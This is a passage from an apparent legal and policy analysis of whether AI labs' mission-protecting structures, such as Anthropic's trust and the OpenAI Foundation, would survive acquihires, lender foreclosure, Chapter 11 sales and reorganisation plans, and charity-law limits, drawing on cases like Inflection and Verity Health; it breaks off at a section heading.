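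- Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees. Most of the 70 accepted, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024).
- Inflection gave Microsoft a nonexclusive licence to its intellectual property.
- Inflection and its shareholders waived any claims against Microsoft over the hiring. Microsoft required this waiver before it made the job offers.
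- Microsoft increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and removed restrictions on how Inflection could use the money.
- Microsoft agreed to lend some of the former employees back to Inflection for technical support.

Microsoft paid $620 million for the licence and $33 million for the waiver, according to Fast Company's *Microsoft’s Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion*. Hutchinson puts the waiver at $30 million. An insider told Fast Company that the total passed $1 billion once pay packages were included. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist. Suleyman's Microsoft stock vests over ten years.

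Investors in Inflection's first funding round were promised $1.50 for every dollar they invested, and those in the second round $1.10. The rounds raised $225 million and $1.3 billion. Paying all investors in cash would therefore have cost nearly $1.8 billion, far more than the $653 million Inflection received. Inflection expected to spend $380 million on buying back shares, so much of the promised return must have depended on something else, perhaps later payments or shares that investors kept.

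Inflection's PBC status gave no one an easy way to stop the deal. Only shareholders could have sued to enforce it, and Hutchinson reports that the investors gave up their right to sue. A shareholder who had kept that right might have argued that Hoffman had a conflict of interest, since he stayed on Inflection's board and, as The Verge noted, was also a director of Microsoft. Because of that conflict, Hoffman could have lost the PBC statute's protection by voting on the deal.

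The charter's purpose was broad enough to fit a very different business. Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* (2024) introduced a new chief executive, Sean White, and a plan to build custom models for commercial customers. That August the company announced a limit on how much free users could talk to Pi, to save computing power. But in July 2026 Inflection AI (2026) still described itself as a PBC, and it released an updated Pi along with a related service to help people through changes such as parenthood or a new career.

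Inflection's directors still have a legal duty to consider its public benefit. But that duty no longer covers the work of the people who built its original models, because they took their consumer AI projects to Microsoft, an ordinary company.

### Later deals

Other large technology companies soon made similar deals. The figures below come from Hutchinson.

| Deal | Who moved | Money |
|---|---|---|
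| Amazon and Adept AI, June 2024 | Co-founders and much of the core engineering team | Investors recovered the $414 million they had put in |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | Noam Shazeer and other key employees | $2.7 billion; investors received about 2.5 times their money, by one estimate |
| Nvidia and Enfabrica, September 2025 | Chief executive Rochan Sankar and other key employees | More than $900 million; Enfabrica had raised about $260 million |

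Meta used a variant in June 2025, when it bought 49% of the data company Scale AI for about $14 billion. Hutchinson considers this version friendlier to existing investors because the buyer also profits if the company does well.

None of these companies had trustees or a nonprofit charged with protecting its mission, so no one has tested whether such a body could stop this kind of deal. The amounts show that a buyer may pay enough to satisfy investors, who might otherwise expect very little from a distressed lab.

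### What competition authorities decided

The CMA treated the Inflection deal as a merger. It reasoned that hiring a team with its shared know-how can amount to taking over part of a business, even if the buyer acquires no other assets. Microsoft had argued that it only hired people who chose to resign, and that Inflection still controlled its own products.

The CMA nevertheless cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 because Inflection was a weak competitor. It put the combined share of UK chatbot visits at 60% to 70%, counting OpenAI's ChatGPT as Microsoft's, with Inflection contributing no more than 5%. The CMA would find it much harder to dismiss Anthropic or OpenAI as a weak competitor. But according to its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024) page, the CMA did not open its formal inquiry until 16 July, almost four months after Microsoft announced it had hired the staff.

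The US Federal Trade Commission investigated the Inflection and Adept deals. Hutchinson thinks both inquiries stalled after the change of administration, but supports this only with an article from August 2024, before the change. *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that the department was examining whether Nvidia had designed its deal with the chip company Groq to avoid review. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross. Nvidia says the arrangement supports innovation, according to Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq*.

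Fridman (2026) argues that US regulators can already require companies to report these deals by treating them as asset purchases. If regulators agreed, the deals would lose much of the speed that attracts buyers. Reporting would still protect competition rather than a lab's mission. Even if an authority undid a licence, it could hardly order hundreds of researchers to return to their old employer.

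### Refusing the licence

Both mission bodies could try to block the licence through the directors they appoint. OpenAI's directors could not justify a dangerous licence by its fee, because their charter bars them from considering money when they decide safety issues.

The board's ability to refuse a licence gives it some leverage, because the buyer needs legal protection. Microsoft told the CMA that it took the licence so that its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. But refusing could leave the lab much worse off. Suppose a distressed lab has 800 researchers, and a buyer offers $3 billion for a licence and jobs for 500 of them. If the board refuses and 400 leave anyway, the lab loses half its researchers and receives nothing.

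The directors might do better to bargain over the terms. They could insist that the buyer run agreed safety tests before releasing anything based on the licensed models, and that the licence end if it did not. These conditions would be easier to enforce than the promises Unilever made when it bought Ben & Jerry's, because the lab would remain independent and the mission body would still choose at least a majority of the directors, who would decide whether to sue. The buyer would probably resist any such condition on new models its researchers built later.

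The lab could also keep its model weights, the files of numbers that a model learns in training. Without them, the buyer couldn't immediately use a dangerous model, and the lab could continue selling access to its models if it could pay for the computing. But the CMA found that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete unless a skilled team keeps developing it. Keeping the weights would also do little to stop Microsoft from using OpenAI's technology, since Microsoft's licence runs through 2032.

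### Why the staff can leave anyway

Employment contracts give a lab limited protection. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in California, where the law voids most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. A lab can sue people who take confidential files or reveal trade secrets, but it can't stop them from using their general skills. The company's board normally controls such claims and can sell them to the buyer, as Inflection's did.

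In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how quickly this can happen. Within three days of the board firing Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned. Altman's return the following day involved no shareholder vote or licence.

If enough founders left Anthropic, their special share would also lapse. The LTBT would keep its board seats, but its directors would have to recruit a new research team with little cash and with shares that had lost much of their value.

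Each employee still has to accept the buyer's offer. Microsoft told the CMA that some Inflection employees stayed or went elsewhere, and that its offers did not depend on how many colleagues accepted. Researchers who cared about a lab's mission could refuse to move, or ask the buyer for safety commitments before they signed. The mission body could encourage this but couldn't decide for them, and they would be weighing it against a secure salary elsewhere.

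## Testing the structures against creditors in foreclosure and Chapter 11

A lab's board must agree to a rescue loan, merger or licence, so a mission body such as the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) or the OpenAI Foundation has some say through the directors it appoints. It loses much of that say after a default, because a secured creditor can sell the lab's collateral without the board's consent. In Chapter 11, a judge can also approve a sale or repayment plan over the mission body's objections.

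### How a lender takes collateral

Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state has adopted, governs most loans secured by property other than land. After a default, the lender may take the collateral without a court order if it can do so peacefully, then sell it privately or at auction. Every part of the sale must be commercially reasonable. The lender normally has to notify the borrower first, but ten days' notice is generally enough when the borrower is a business. If the price doesn't cover the debt, the borrower still owes the difference.

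| Collateral | How the lender gets value from it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sells them | Labs rent most of theirs, and used chips lose value fast |
| Customers' unpaid bills | Tells customers to pay the lender | New bills stop if the lab closes |
| Computing contracts | Sells them, if the supplier agrees | The supplier can usually refuse to serve a new customer |
| Model weights | Sells the files and the rights to use them | The buyer needs computing power and skilled staff |
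| Shares in a subsidiary | Votes or sells the shares | The subsidiary's own creditors get paid first |

Nobody knows what a leading lab's weights would fetch in a forced sale. Copyright may not protect them, because a training process produced them rather than a person. If it doesn't, their legal protection depends mostly on secrecy. Bidders would want to test a model before paying billions for it, and the lender would have to allow that without leaking the weights. Article 9 doesn't require the lender to ask whether the buyer would use the model safely.

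Shares in a subsidiary may be the most dangerous collateral for a mission body. If a lab keeps its models, staff and customer contracts in a subsidiary, a lender with a claim on the subsidiary's shares can sell a working business whole. The LTBT's Class T share and the Foundation's Class N stock are shares in the parent company, so neither body would have the right to choose the subsidiary's directors after the sale.

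### Where section 272 removes the shareholder vote

After the *Stream TV* ruling, Delaware amended section 272 of its corporation law so that the lender, or the board in the lender's place, can sell pledged assets without a shareholder vote. Under the amended section, *Mortgage or pledge of assets* (Delaware Code, 2025), the board can sell to the lender or to anyone else, provided the assets are worth no more than the debt the sale cancels.

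The limit on value protects shareholders less than it appears to. If a lab handed over models worth $14 billion to cancel a $10 billion debt, the sale would exceed the limit and require a shareholder vote. But even without that vote, a completed sale stands if the buyer gave something of value and acted in good faith. Shareholders can ask a judge to stop the sale beforehand or sue the directors for damages later, but they would have to prove what the models were worth. A payment to the company or its shareholders creates no presumption that the assets were worth more than the debt, so a lender could offer shareholders a few hundred million dollars to keep them from going to court.

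The amendment covers only pledged assets. Skadden's *Proposed Changes to Delaware Law* (2023) describes it as a safe harbour that neither overrules the *Stream TV* decision nor creates a general exception for insolvent companies. An insolvent lab that wanted to sell unpledged models outside bankruptcy would still need a shareholder vote, and might struggle to get one. Richards, Layton & Finger's *The Failure of Failing Business* (2022) points out that shareholders who expect nothing from a sale have little incentive to approve it.

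Section 272 removes a vote that, at Anthropic, belongs in practice to the founders. At OpenAI, the Foundation could lose its veto over asset sales unless the charter expressly covers sales under that section. Greenberg Traurig's *Drafting of Corporate and M&A Documents for 2023 Delaware General Corporation Law* (2023) discusses protective clauses that would do this. Even an express clause would probably stop only a sale that the board agreed to, because a lender foreclosing under Article 9 uses its own rights and doesn't need the company to act.

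A veto over the pledge itself, which section 272 allows a charter to include, would protect a mission body better. The charter could require the trust's or the Foundation's consent before anyone pledged model weights or shares in the company that owns them. OpenAI's published list of acts that need the Foundation's approval does not include such pledges.

### Whether a mission body can block a filing

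A Chapter 11 filing stops a foreclosure, at least temporarily. State law determines who may file for a company, as the US Supreme Court held in *Price v. Gurney* (1945), and in Delaware the board normally decides. A mission body might want to prevent a filing because the case could end with its shares cancelled. Courts disagree about whether a charter can give anyone the power to block a filing.

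Courts are most hostile to lenders who try to block a bankruptcy filing. Intervention Energy, a North Dakota oil and gas producer, owed about $140 million to the investment fund EIG and had broken its loan terms. In December 2015 EIG agreed to waive the defaults if the company raised $30 million of equity by the following June. In return, EIG bought one of the company's 22,000,001 ownership units for $1, and the company changed its operating agreement so that it couldn't file for bankruptcy without every unit holder's approval.

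The company filed anyway, twelve days before the deadline. Two weeks later, in *In re Intervention Energy Holdings, LLC*, Judge Carey of the Delaware bankruptcy court refused to dismiss the case. He held that EIG's veto was "tantamount to an absolute waiver" of the right to seek bankruptcy protection and therefore void. The ruling was narrow because it concerned a single minority owner that was mainly a creditor of the company, owed no duty to anyone but itself, and held a veto whose only purpose was to block a bankruptcy filing.

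Franchise Services of North America, a car-rental company, lost a similar argument in 2018. A subsidiary of its investment bank had paid $15 million for preferred stock that would convert into 49.76% of the company. Before filing for bankruptcy, the charter required the company to get separate consent from the holders of most of the preferred stock and the holders of most of the common stock. The company filed without asking them. The bank also claimed an unpaid $500,000 fee, so the company argued that a creditor was blocking its bankruptcy. The bankruptcy court dismissed the company's case.

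The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi upheld the dismissal. It held that a genuine shareholder doesn't lose its vote just because it is also a creditor. Jones Day's *Fifth Circuit Rules That Corporate Charter Provision Requiring Shareholder Consent for Bankruptcy* (2018) notes that the court left open a different result if the creditor had no stake in the company, or had bought one only to make sure it could collect a debt. The court declined to decide whether such vetoes are valid in general.

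Neither mission body is a lender, so rulings about shareholders who aren't creditors matter more to them. Delaware's bankruptcy judges have split on these. McNeill, in *Is the Price Right?*, an article from December 2025, compares three cases:

- In *Pace Industries* (2020), a holder of $37 million of preferred stock tried to stop a filing whose plan would pay every creditor in full. Judge Walrath held the veto void and found that the shareholder owed duties to the insolvent company's creditors.
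- In *Retrotope* (2022), Judge Dorsey held that a clause requiring two-thirds of shareholders to consent could not stop the directors from carrying out their duty to creditors.
- In *PhysIQ* (2023), Judge Shannon enforced a similar clause and dismissed the bankruptcy. An exception for insolvent companies, Shannon reasoned, "would quickly swallow the rule".

If the OpenAI Foundation had a written veto over bankruptcy filings, a judge who followed *PhysIQ* would probably enforce it, and one who followed *Pace* probably wouldn't. Large companies can often choose where to file, so a board that wanted to file despite a veto would have good reason to avoid Texas, where *Franchise Services* is binding. The veto holder's independence may also matter. In January 2025 an Illinois bankruptcy judge dismissed a property company's filing because an independent manager hadn't consented, and Windels Marx's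 *Bankruptcy Judge Upholds Lender-Imposed Independent Manager Consent Requirement for Borrower's Bankruptcy Filing* suggests that a manager's degree of independence could decide such cases, which would help trustees with no financial stake.

A mission body might get the same result by replacing the company's directors before they vote to file. Owners have used this power for the opposite purpose, to help a filing go ahead. When the shopping-centre company General Growth Properties went bankrupt in 2009, it replaced the independent directors of some subsidiaries less than 30 days before those subsidiaries filed. The subsidiaries' lenders had relied on those directors to guard against a filing, but the judge found no bad faith.

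Blocking a bankruptcy filing could easily make things worse, because the lab would still be in default and its secured lenders could continue the foreclosure. Unsecured creditors could also force the lab into bankruptcy, which usually takes only three of them with fairly small undisputed claims. A veto over filing gives a mission body some bargaining power for a few weeks, but it can't keep a lab with no money running.

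A rescuer may hold such a veto instead. The funds that took control of MPower Financing in 2025 obtained one. They already owned about a quarter of the company's common stock, so they look more like the investor in *Franchise Services* than like EIG, which held a $1 unit.

### Replacing directors during the case

The mission bodies' main power is choosing directors, and a Chapter 11 filing doesn't automatically end it. The leading case involved Johns-Manville, an asbestos manufacturer facing billions of dollars of claims. In August 1985, after three years in bankruptcy, the company agreed on a plan to compensate victims that could have diluted its shareholders by 90% or more. A shareholder committee sued in Delaware to force a shareholders' meeting, hoping to elect directors who would reconsider the plan. The bankruptcy judge ordered the committee to drop the suit.

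Mahoney (1986), writing for the federal appeals court in New York, reversed that order. Shareholders can normally elect a new board during a reorganisation, and a judge may stop them only if there is "clear abuse" and the election would cause irreparable harm. Seeking more bargaining power or causing some delay isn't abuse, but seriously endangering the whole reorganisation would be. The appeals court sent the case back for a hearing on that question.

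Judge Oakes dissented, writing that the shareholders had accepted the board for three years and were now trying to restart the negotiations while injured people waited for compensation. A mission body that tried to replace a lab's directors late in a case would face the same objection from unpaid staff and suppliers.

A footnote in the majority opinion is more worrying for the mission bodies. Mahoney wrote that if Manville was insolvent, a judge could probably refuse the shareholders a meeting, because they would "no longer be real parties in interest". If OpenAI were insolvent, the OpenAI Foundation's shares would have no value, so the footnote might apply to it directly. It applies less clearly to the LTBT, whose share had no financial value even when Anthropic was healthy. The trustees could argue that insolvency had changed nothing about their interest. Creditors would reply that someone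 with no money at stake shouldn't control a company that owes them billions. No court has decided this question.

Neither body necessarily needs a meeting to replace directors. The Foundation could replace OpenAI's by written consent, and creditors would then have to ask the judge to prevent or undo the change. But the new directors would have the same duties to creditors as the old ones. Creditors could also ask the judge to appoint a bankruptcy trustee, an outsider who runs the company in place of the board. If the judge did, the mission body could still choose directors, but they would no longer manage the company.

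### What the lender in the case can demand

A bankrupt lab needs new money to pay its staff and keep its models running. If nobody will lend on ordinary terms, section 364 of the Bankruptcy Code lets the judge rank a new loan ahead of the other costs of the case and secure it on assets the lab hasn't yet pledged. The judge can also rank it ahead of existing secured loans, provided those lenders have adequate protection against loss. A lab that hadn't pledged its model weights for earlier loans might have to pledge them for this one.

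Lenders in these cases usually insist on a weekly budget and deadlines for selling the business. The loan terms often put the company in default if it misses a deadline or the judge appoints a bankruptcy trustee. These terms resemble those of a rescue loan outside court, but a judge has to approve them after notice to other parties. The mission body could normally read the main terms and object, which it might not have been able to do before the filing. The judge could strike out a term that went too far, but the lender could then refuse to lend.

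AppHarvest, a Kentucky company that grew vegetables in greenhouses, shows how fast a Chapter 11 case can move. It was a public benefit corporation (PBC) with more than $300 million of debt and lease obligations when it filed in July 2023. At the first hearing, the court approved its request for a $29.6 million bankruptcy loan, according to Sidley (2023), the company's law firm. AppHarvest planned to sell its operations in about 60 days, and its largest secured creditor, Equilibrium Capital, was already the proposed lead bidder.

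Hampson (2025) argues in *Bankruptcy Fiduciaries* that a lender with extraordinary control over a bankrupt company's decisions may owe duties to the company and its creditors as a group. A mission body could use that argument against a lender who had dictated every important decision. But it is a scholar's proposal in an unsettled area of law, and lenders' lawyers would try to keep their clients' control just below that level.

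### How a sale leaves the charter behind

In a section 363 sale, the bankrupt company sells assets with a judge's permission. It usually finds a lead bidder, called a stalking horse, whose offer sets the minimum price, and then holds an auction. A secured lender can generally bid the debt it is owed instead of cash. A lender with a $6 billion claim could bid $6 billion for the collateral without raising any money, while a rival would need the full amount in cash.

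The buyer normally creates a new company to receive the models, contracts and equipment, and can give it any charter the buyer likes. The old company keeps its charter, PBC status, debts and the sale proceeds, then pays its creditors and closes. Until then, the LTBT could still elect four directors of Anthropic, but they would oversee only the sale proceeds and the payments to creditors. The trust would have no share in the new company, and the buyer would have no duty under the old charter to pursue Anthropic's purpose.

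Shareholders don't ordinarily vote on a section 363 sale. The company must give notice, attend a hearing and show a sound business purpose, according to *2017 Delaware Views from the Bench* (2017), a collection of American Bankruptcy Institute conference papers. Section 303 of Delaware's corporation law also lets a company in bankruptcy carry out court orders without further action by its directors or shareholders. A court order approving an asset sale would therefore probably override the Foundation's veto. The Foundation might still delay the sale by arguing that the company had no authority to propose it.

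The mission body's best chance would be to support a buyer at the hearing who promised to keep the lab's safety work. Silberglied (2021) explains that the winning bid usually has to be "higher and better", and courts have recognised that "better" must mean more than the highest price. Silberglied asks whether a judge could approve a lower bid because it saved jobs. A lower bid that preserved safety testing raises much the same question, and a judge would find it far easier to approve if it also offered something creditors wanted, such as a faster closing or fewer conditions.

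Judges tend not to examine an auctioned sale closely, because they take the auction as evidence of a fair price. The next-best bidder may also have left by the time anyone appeals. Charitable conditions and promises to the public, such as those at issue in the 23andMe bankruptcy, may bind a buyer in ways that a corporate purpose doesn't.

### Contracts and licences that need consent

A buyer would need Anthropic's computing contracts as well as its models. Section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company keep, reject, or transfer to a buyer a contract that both sides are still performing, and it overrides most clauses that forbid a transfer. To take over a computing contract, the buyer would have to make sure the supplier received any overdue payments and show that it could pay in future. Google or Amazon couldn't refuse merely because its contract forbade the transfer.

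Some contracts can't be transferred without the other party's consent, because law outside bankruptcy lets that party refuse to deal with a stranger. This is generally true of nonexclusive patent and copyright licences, but courts disagree about exclusive ones. The restriction could cover a lab's licences for training data, software and patented methods. For example, a publisher that had licensed its archive to OpenAI could refuse to let a buyer use it, or charge for permission.

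Even without a sale, a lab that filed in Delaware to reorganise under its existing governance could need permission from the owners of technology it was already using. The federal appeals courts covering Delaware and California read section 365 to mean that if a bankrupt company would need consent to transfer a licence, it can't formally keep the licence without that consent, even if it has no plan to transfer it. Some other courts let a company with no such plan keep the licence.

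A bankrupt company also needs consent to collect on promises of new money, because Section 365 doesn't let it enforce another party's contract to lend it money or buy its securities. In bankruptcy, Anthropic therefore couldn't count on Google's remaining conditional investment as emergency funding, and it probably couldn't count on Broadcom's promise to accept notes instead of rent either.

Licences a lab grants to others have more protection. If OpenAI rejected its agreement with Microsoft in bankruptcy, section 365(n) would let Microsoft keep its rights to the technology as they stood when the case began, as long as it kept paying the required royalties. Microsoft could continue using the existing models but probably couldn't demand models that OpenAI or a buyer developed afterwards. Courts have not fully settled how this protection works in a section 363 sale, so Microsoft would need to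 object early if a buyer tried to acquire the models free of its licence.

### What a reorganisation plan can cancel

A lab can propose a plan that keeps the company alive instead of selling its business, often by giving creditors most or all of the new shares. The Bankruptcy Code allows a plan to cancel old shares and amend the charter. Delaware's section 303 lets the company take both steps without the separate board or shareholder votes that state law would otherwise require. The Class N holder's consent rights in OpenAI's charter would therefore probably not stop an amendment that a judge had approved.

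A Chapter 11 plan can cancel every class of shares, including one with no economic value. The Bankruptcy Code treats any share in a corporation as an equity security, so Anthropic's Class T share qualifies. If the plan gives shareholders nothing, the law presumes that they reject it, but the judge can still approve it. The plan must leave nothing for anyone who ranks below them, and it meets this requirement because shareholders rank last. The trustees could argue that their power over the board is worth something, but they would have trouble turning that into a claim for payment or a right to keep the share.

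The ranking rules could even prevent the company from leaving the trust in place. In *Norwest Bank Worthington v. Ahlers* (1988), a farming couple wanted to keep their farm without paying their creditors in full. The US Supreme Court held that an ownership interest counts as property even if it has value "only for purposes of control". The Class T share is that kind of interest, so if a class of unsecured creditors rejected the plan and wasn't paid in full, the trust apparently couldn't keep the share on account of having owned it before.

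Anthropic's computing suppliers could heavily influence that vote. A class of creditors accepts a plan only if those voting for it hold at least two-thirds of the debt voted and make up more than half the voters. If Anthropic rejected its long-term computing contracts, the suppliers would have unsecured claims for their losses, less whatever they could recover by renting the capacity to others. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Amazon and Google each exceed $100 billion, so either company might hold more than a third of the debt in its class, enough to make the class reject any plan that kept the trust.

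Creditors could also agree to keep the trust if they thought it helped attract researchers or made regulators less hostile. A Chapter 11 plan could issue the trustees a new share with the same powers. But the creditors would choose the terms, and they could give the trust two board seats instead of four or let shareholders end it by a simple majority.

A lab's governance structure has a much better chance of surviving if the lab files while it is still worth more than its debts. If the lab has only run out of cash, a plan might pay creditors over several years, leave every share in place and keep the mission body's powers unchanged. The *Johns-Manville* footnote about insolvency wouldn't apply either. Directors who want to preserve the structure therefore have a reason to file early. But filing can drive away customers and staff, and few boards choose bankruptcy while they still hope to find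 a rescuer.

### The ban on nonvoting shares

A reorganised lab would have to change its share structure even if creditors liked the old one. Section 1123(a)(6) of the Bankruptcy Code requires a plan to amend the company's charter to prohibit issuing nonvoting equity securities. If there are several classes of voting shares, the plan must also distribute voting power among them in an "appropriate" way. The rule is meant to give creditors who exchange their claims for shares a say in the company.

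Chapter 11 bars a reorganised company from issuing nonvoting shares, so a reorganised Anthropic couldn't issue its nonvoting Class N shares again. If Amazon and Google received shares for their unpaid claims, those shares would need votes. At OpenAI, the Foundation must normally approve any new shares that vote on directors, but a plan that paid creditors in stock would have to give that stock votes of some kind. A judge would almost certainly put the federal requirement ahead of the Foundation's approval right.

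Whether a reorganised company could have a share like Class T is harder to say. The share's only function is to elect directors, so it isn't a nonvoting share. The dispute would be over whether it is appropriate for trustees with no money in the company to choose four of its seven directors while the new shareholders choose three. Creditors opposed to the trust would say no. Supporters could point to section 1123(a)(7), which requires a plan's method of choosing directors to be consistent with public policy as well as the interests of creditors and shareholders. There is little case law on either side, but a judge would be more likely to accept the arrangement if the creditors had voted for it.

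The ban on nonvoting shares may not last, because reorganised companies often adopt charters that let shareholders later amend or remove it as far as the law allows. A lab might start issuing nonvoting shares again some years after leaving bankruptcy, but its new owners would already have the votes by then.

### Whether the public purpose continues

The law is unsettled on whether a PBC's directors must keep balancing profit against the public benefit during Chapter 11. Hampson argues that they must, because a federal statute requires the managers of a bankrupt business to follow state law. The Supreme Court said in 1985 that a bankruptcy trustee should "maximize the value of the estate", but Hampson notes that the case involved a liquidation, so it applies less clearly to a company trying to survive. Hampson also suggests that judges could appoint a "benefit committee" to represent a company's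 public purpose, much as official committees represent creditors.

Even on this view, directors could consider the purpose when they chose a bidder or drafted a plan, but they couldn't use it to take away a secured lender's protection or change the order in which creditors get paid. *When Benefit Corporations File For Bankruptcy, Will Anything Be Different?* (Hampson, 2022) acknowledged that the argument might be wrong and that courts could take some time to settle it. At the time, Hampson had found only one bankruptcy of a benefit corporation, Medolac Laboratories in Nevada, and the issue hadn't come up in that case.

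AppHarvest's bankruptcy the next year was a larger test, but it seems to have produced no ruling on the question. When it filed, AppHarvest (2023) described itself as a public benefit corporation that provided "good jobs in Appalachia" as well as affordable produce. Sidley (2023) reported that the case ended in less than 60 days with the sale of all four greenhouse farms and broad legal releases for directors and officers. Sidley's account doesn't mention the public benefit. In a case that short, anyone who wanted a judge to rule on a lab's purpose would have to raise it in the first few weeks, while the lab was still arranging the money to stay open.

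## Testing whether a bankruptcy sale must honour charitable and public promises

A company's public purpose gives a bankruptcy judge little reason to refuse a sale, but the law protects a charity's property more strongly. A charity controls OpenAI's business, and in 2025 it also made promises to California and Delaware about control and safety. A buyer in bankruptcy would want to take OpenAI's models free of any obligation to the charity or the states.

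### Special rules for nonprofits

Creditors can force an ordinary company into bankruptcy, but section 303 of the Bankruptcy Code doesn't let them do this to a nonprofit. If a nonprofit chooses to file for Chapter 11, a judge can't turn the case into a Chapter 7 liquidation unless the nonprofit asks. Three other sections restrict what happens to its property:

- Section 363(d) lets a bankrupt nonprofit sell property only in the ways that nonbankruptcy law allows nonprofits to.
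- Section 541(f) covers tax-exempt charities. It lets them transfer property to an organisation that isn't one only on the conditions that would have applied without a bankruptcy.
- Section 1129(a)(16) makes transfers under a Chapter 11 plan follow the laws that govern transfers by nonprofits.

Those laws are mostly state charity laws. California, for example, requires a nonprofit that runs a hospital to get the attorney general's written consent before selling a material part of its assets to a for-profit buyer. In July 2016 a judge approved the sale of Gardens Regional Hospital, a bankrupt nonprofit, to a for-profit company for about $19.5 million. The hospital still asked for the attorney general's consent, and the attorney general gave it, with conditions, almost four months after the judge's approval, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California.

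### Whether the rules cover OpenAI's business

The protection depends on which organisation files for bankruptcy. If the OpenAI Foundation filed, the rules would cover everything it owned, including its ordinary shares in OpenAI Group and the Class N stock that elects the board. A creditor who wanted that stock would have to satisfy charity law first. But OpenAI Group runs the business and would owe most of the debts, so it is much more likely to file.

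The models, code and contracts belong to the for-profit side. Sections 363(d) and 541(f) apply when the bankrupt organisation is itself a nonprofit, and having a charity choose its directors doesn't make a company a charity. In the *Memorandum Opinion* on the sale of the genetic testing company 23andMe, Judge Brian Walsh of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri wrote that section 363(d)(1) "applies only to a non-profit debtor". 23andMe had no nonprofit parent, so Walsh wasn't considering a structure like OpenAI's, but the wording of the statute suggests the same limit would apply there.

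The Foundation could invoke section 1129(a)(16), which doesn't expressly require the nonprofit to be the bankrupt party. If a plan for OpenAI Group cancelled the Class N stock and gave new voting shares to creditors, the Foundation could argue that the plan transferred a nonprofit's property and therefore had to comply with charity law. Creditors would reply that cancelling a share is not a transfer by its owner. They probably have the better argument, since otherwise any charity that owned a few shares in a bankrupt company could obstruct its reorganisation.

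An attorney general could also claim that some of OpenAI Group's own assets are still charitable, because the nonprofit developed the early technology. Property that a bankrupt company holds in trust for someone else generally isn't available to its creditors. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes concessions that "ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose". But OpenAI built its current models years after it moved the business into a for-profit subsidiary, largely with investors' money, and both states allowed the 2025 restructuring to go ahead. A judge might well conclude that the charitable asset is now the Foundation's stake in the company, and that stake could be worthless by then.

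### The conditions on Verity's hospitals

Verity Health System was a nonprofit with six California hospitals. In 2015 the attorney general approved a restructuring of its predecessor that brought in the hedge fund BlueMountain, but imposed conditions on the hospitals. O'Connor Hospital had 21 conditions and Saint Louise Regional Hospital had 22, including minimum levels of emergency, intensive and cardiac care. The conditions were written to bind "any and all current and future owners".

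Verity filed for Chapter 11 in August 2018 and agreed to sell those two hospitals to Santa Clara County. The Becker's Hospital Review article *Judge rejects attorney general's attempt to block sale of 2 California hospitals* gives the price as $235 million. Verity's bankers had emailed more than 170 potential buyers, and no one else bid. The contract let the county refuse an order that left the conditions in place. The attorney general, by then Xavier Becerra, agreed not to enforce five of the conditions against the county but wanted to keep the rest.

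Judge Ernest Robles of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California ruled for Verity that December in his *Memorandum of Decision Overruling Objections of the California Attorney General* (2018). Part of the ruling was based on a drafting mistake by Becerra's office, which had told the court in writing that it "does not object" to the sale and explained only at the hearing that it did object to removing the conditions. Robles held that the office had given up the objection, then explained why the objection would have failed anyway.

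Because Verity was a nonprofit, section 363(d)(1) required the sale to comply with state law. Section 363(f)(1) lets a buyer take property free of someone else's "interest" in it if nonbankruptcy law permits. Robles treated the conditions as such an interest because whoever owned the hospitals would have to pay for the services. Robles concluded that state law permitted their removal because the attorney general's power to review hospital sales covered for-profit buyers and certain member-owned corporations, but not the county, a public body with its own legal duty to care for poor residents.

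Becerra relied on a statute that lets the attorney general enforce such conditions "to the fullest extent provided by law". Robles answered that no other law made these conditions binding on the county. The clause about future owners didn't bind the county either, because the attorney general couldn't gain new powers by writing them into the conditions. The county took over the hospitals in February 2019.

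### How the other Verity sales ended

Verity next agreed to sell its four remaining hospitals for $610 million to Strategic Global Management (SGM), a for-profit company that did need the attorney general's consent. Bloomberg Law's *California Clears Way for Sale of Verity Hospitals, With Strings* (2019) reported that Becerra consented on condition that the hospitals stay open for at least five years and provide set amounts of charity care. In October 2019 Robles held that Verity could sell free of the conditions SGM hadn't accepted. So the judge was willing to remove some of the state's conditions even though the state had a clear right to review the buyer.

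Becerra agreed not to appeal if the judge entered an order that his office and Verity had negotiated. SGM still didn't buy the hospitals. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California (2020) says that SGM missed a court deadline of 5 December, although it risked losing a $30 million deposit and paying up to $60 million in damages. Verity alleged that SGM's chief executive had admitted the company couldn't raise the money.

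The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California's *Memorandum of Decision* (2019) put Verity's losses at about $450,000 a day. At that rate, Verity lost roughly $32 million during the delay between Becerra's consent and the missed deadline. California's health department was also withholding some payments to recover money it said it had overpaid, which reduced the hospitals' cash while another state agency was setting terms for their future.

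In 2020 another buyer, Prime Healthcare, agreed to pay more than $350 million for one of the four hospitals, St. Francis Medical Center. The American Bankruptcy Institute reported that Verity challenged three of the attorney general's 21 conditions as too burdensome. Robles again ruled for Verity. Within two days, Prime and the attorney general settled, and Robles withdrew the ruling as part of the settlement.

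The *Order Approving Stipulation Resolving Debtors' Emergency Motion* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California, 2020) approved a settlement in which Prime accepted $9.35 million a year of charity care and about $1.6 million a year of community services, which it could fund entirely with grants. The attorney general dropped a demand that Prime keep an existing affiliation agreement. The conditions that Verity hadn't challenged stayed enforceable in state court. The parties told the judge that the settlement was essential to satisfy Prime's lenders, so the attorney general had some bargaining power even after losing.

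### When a bankrupt seller has to obey

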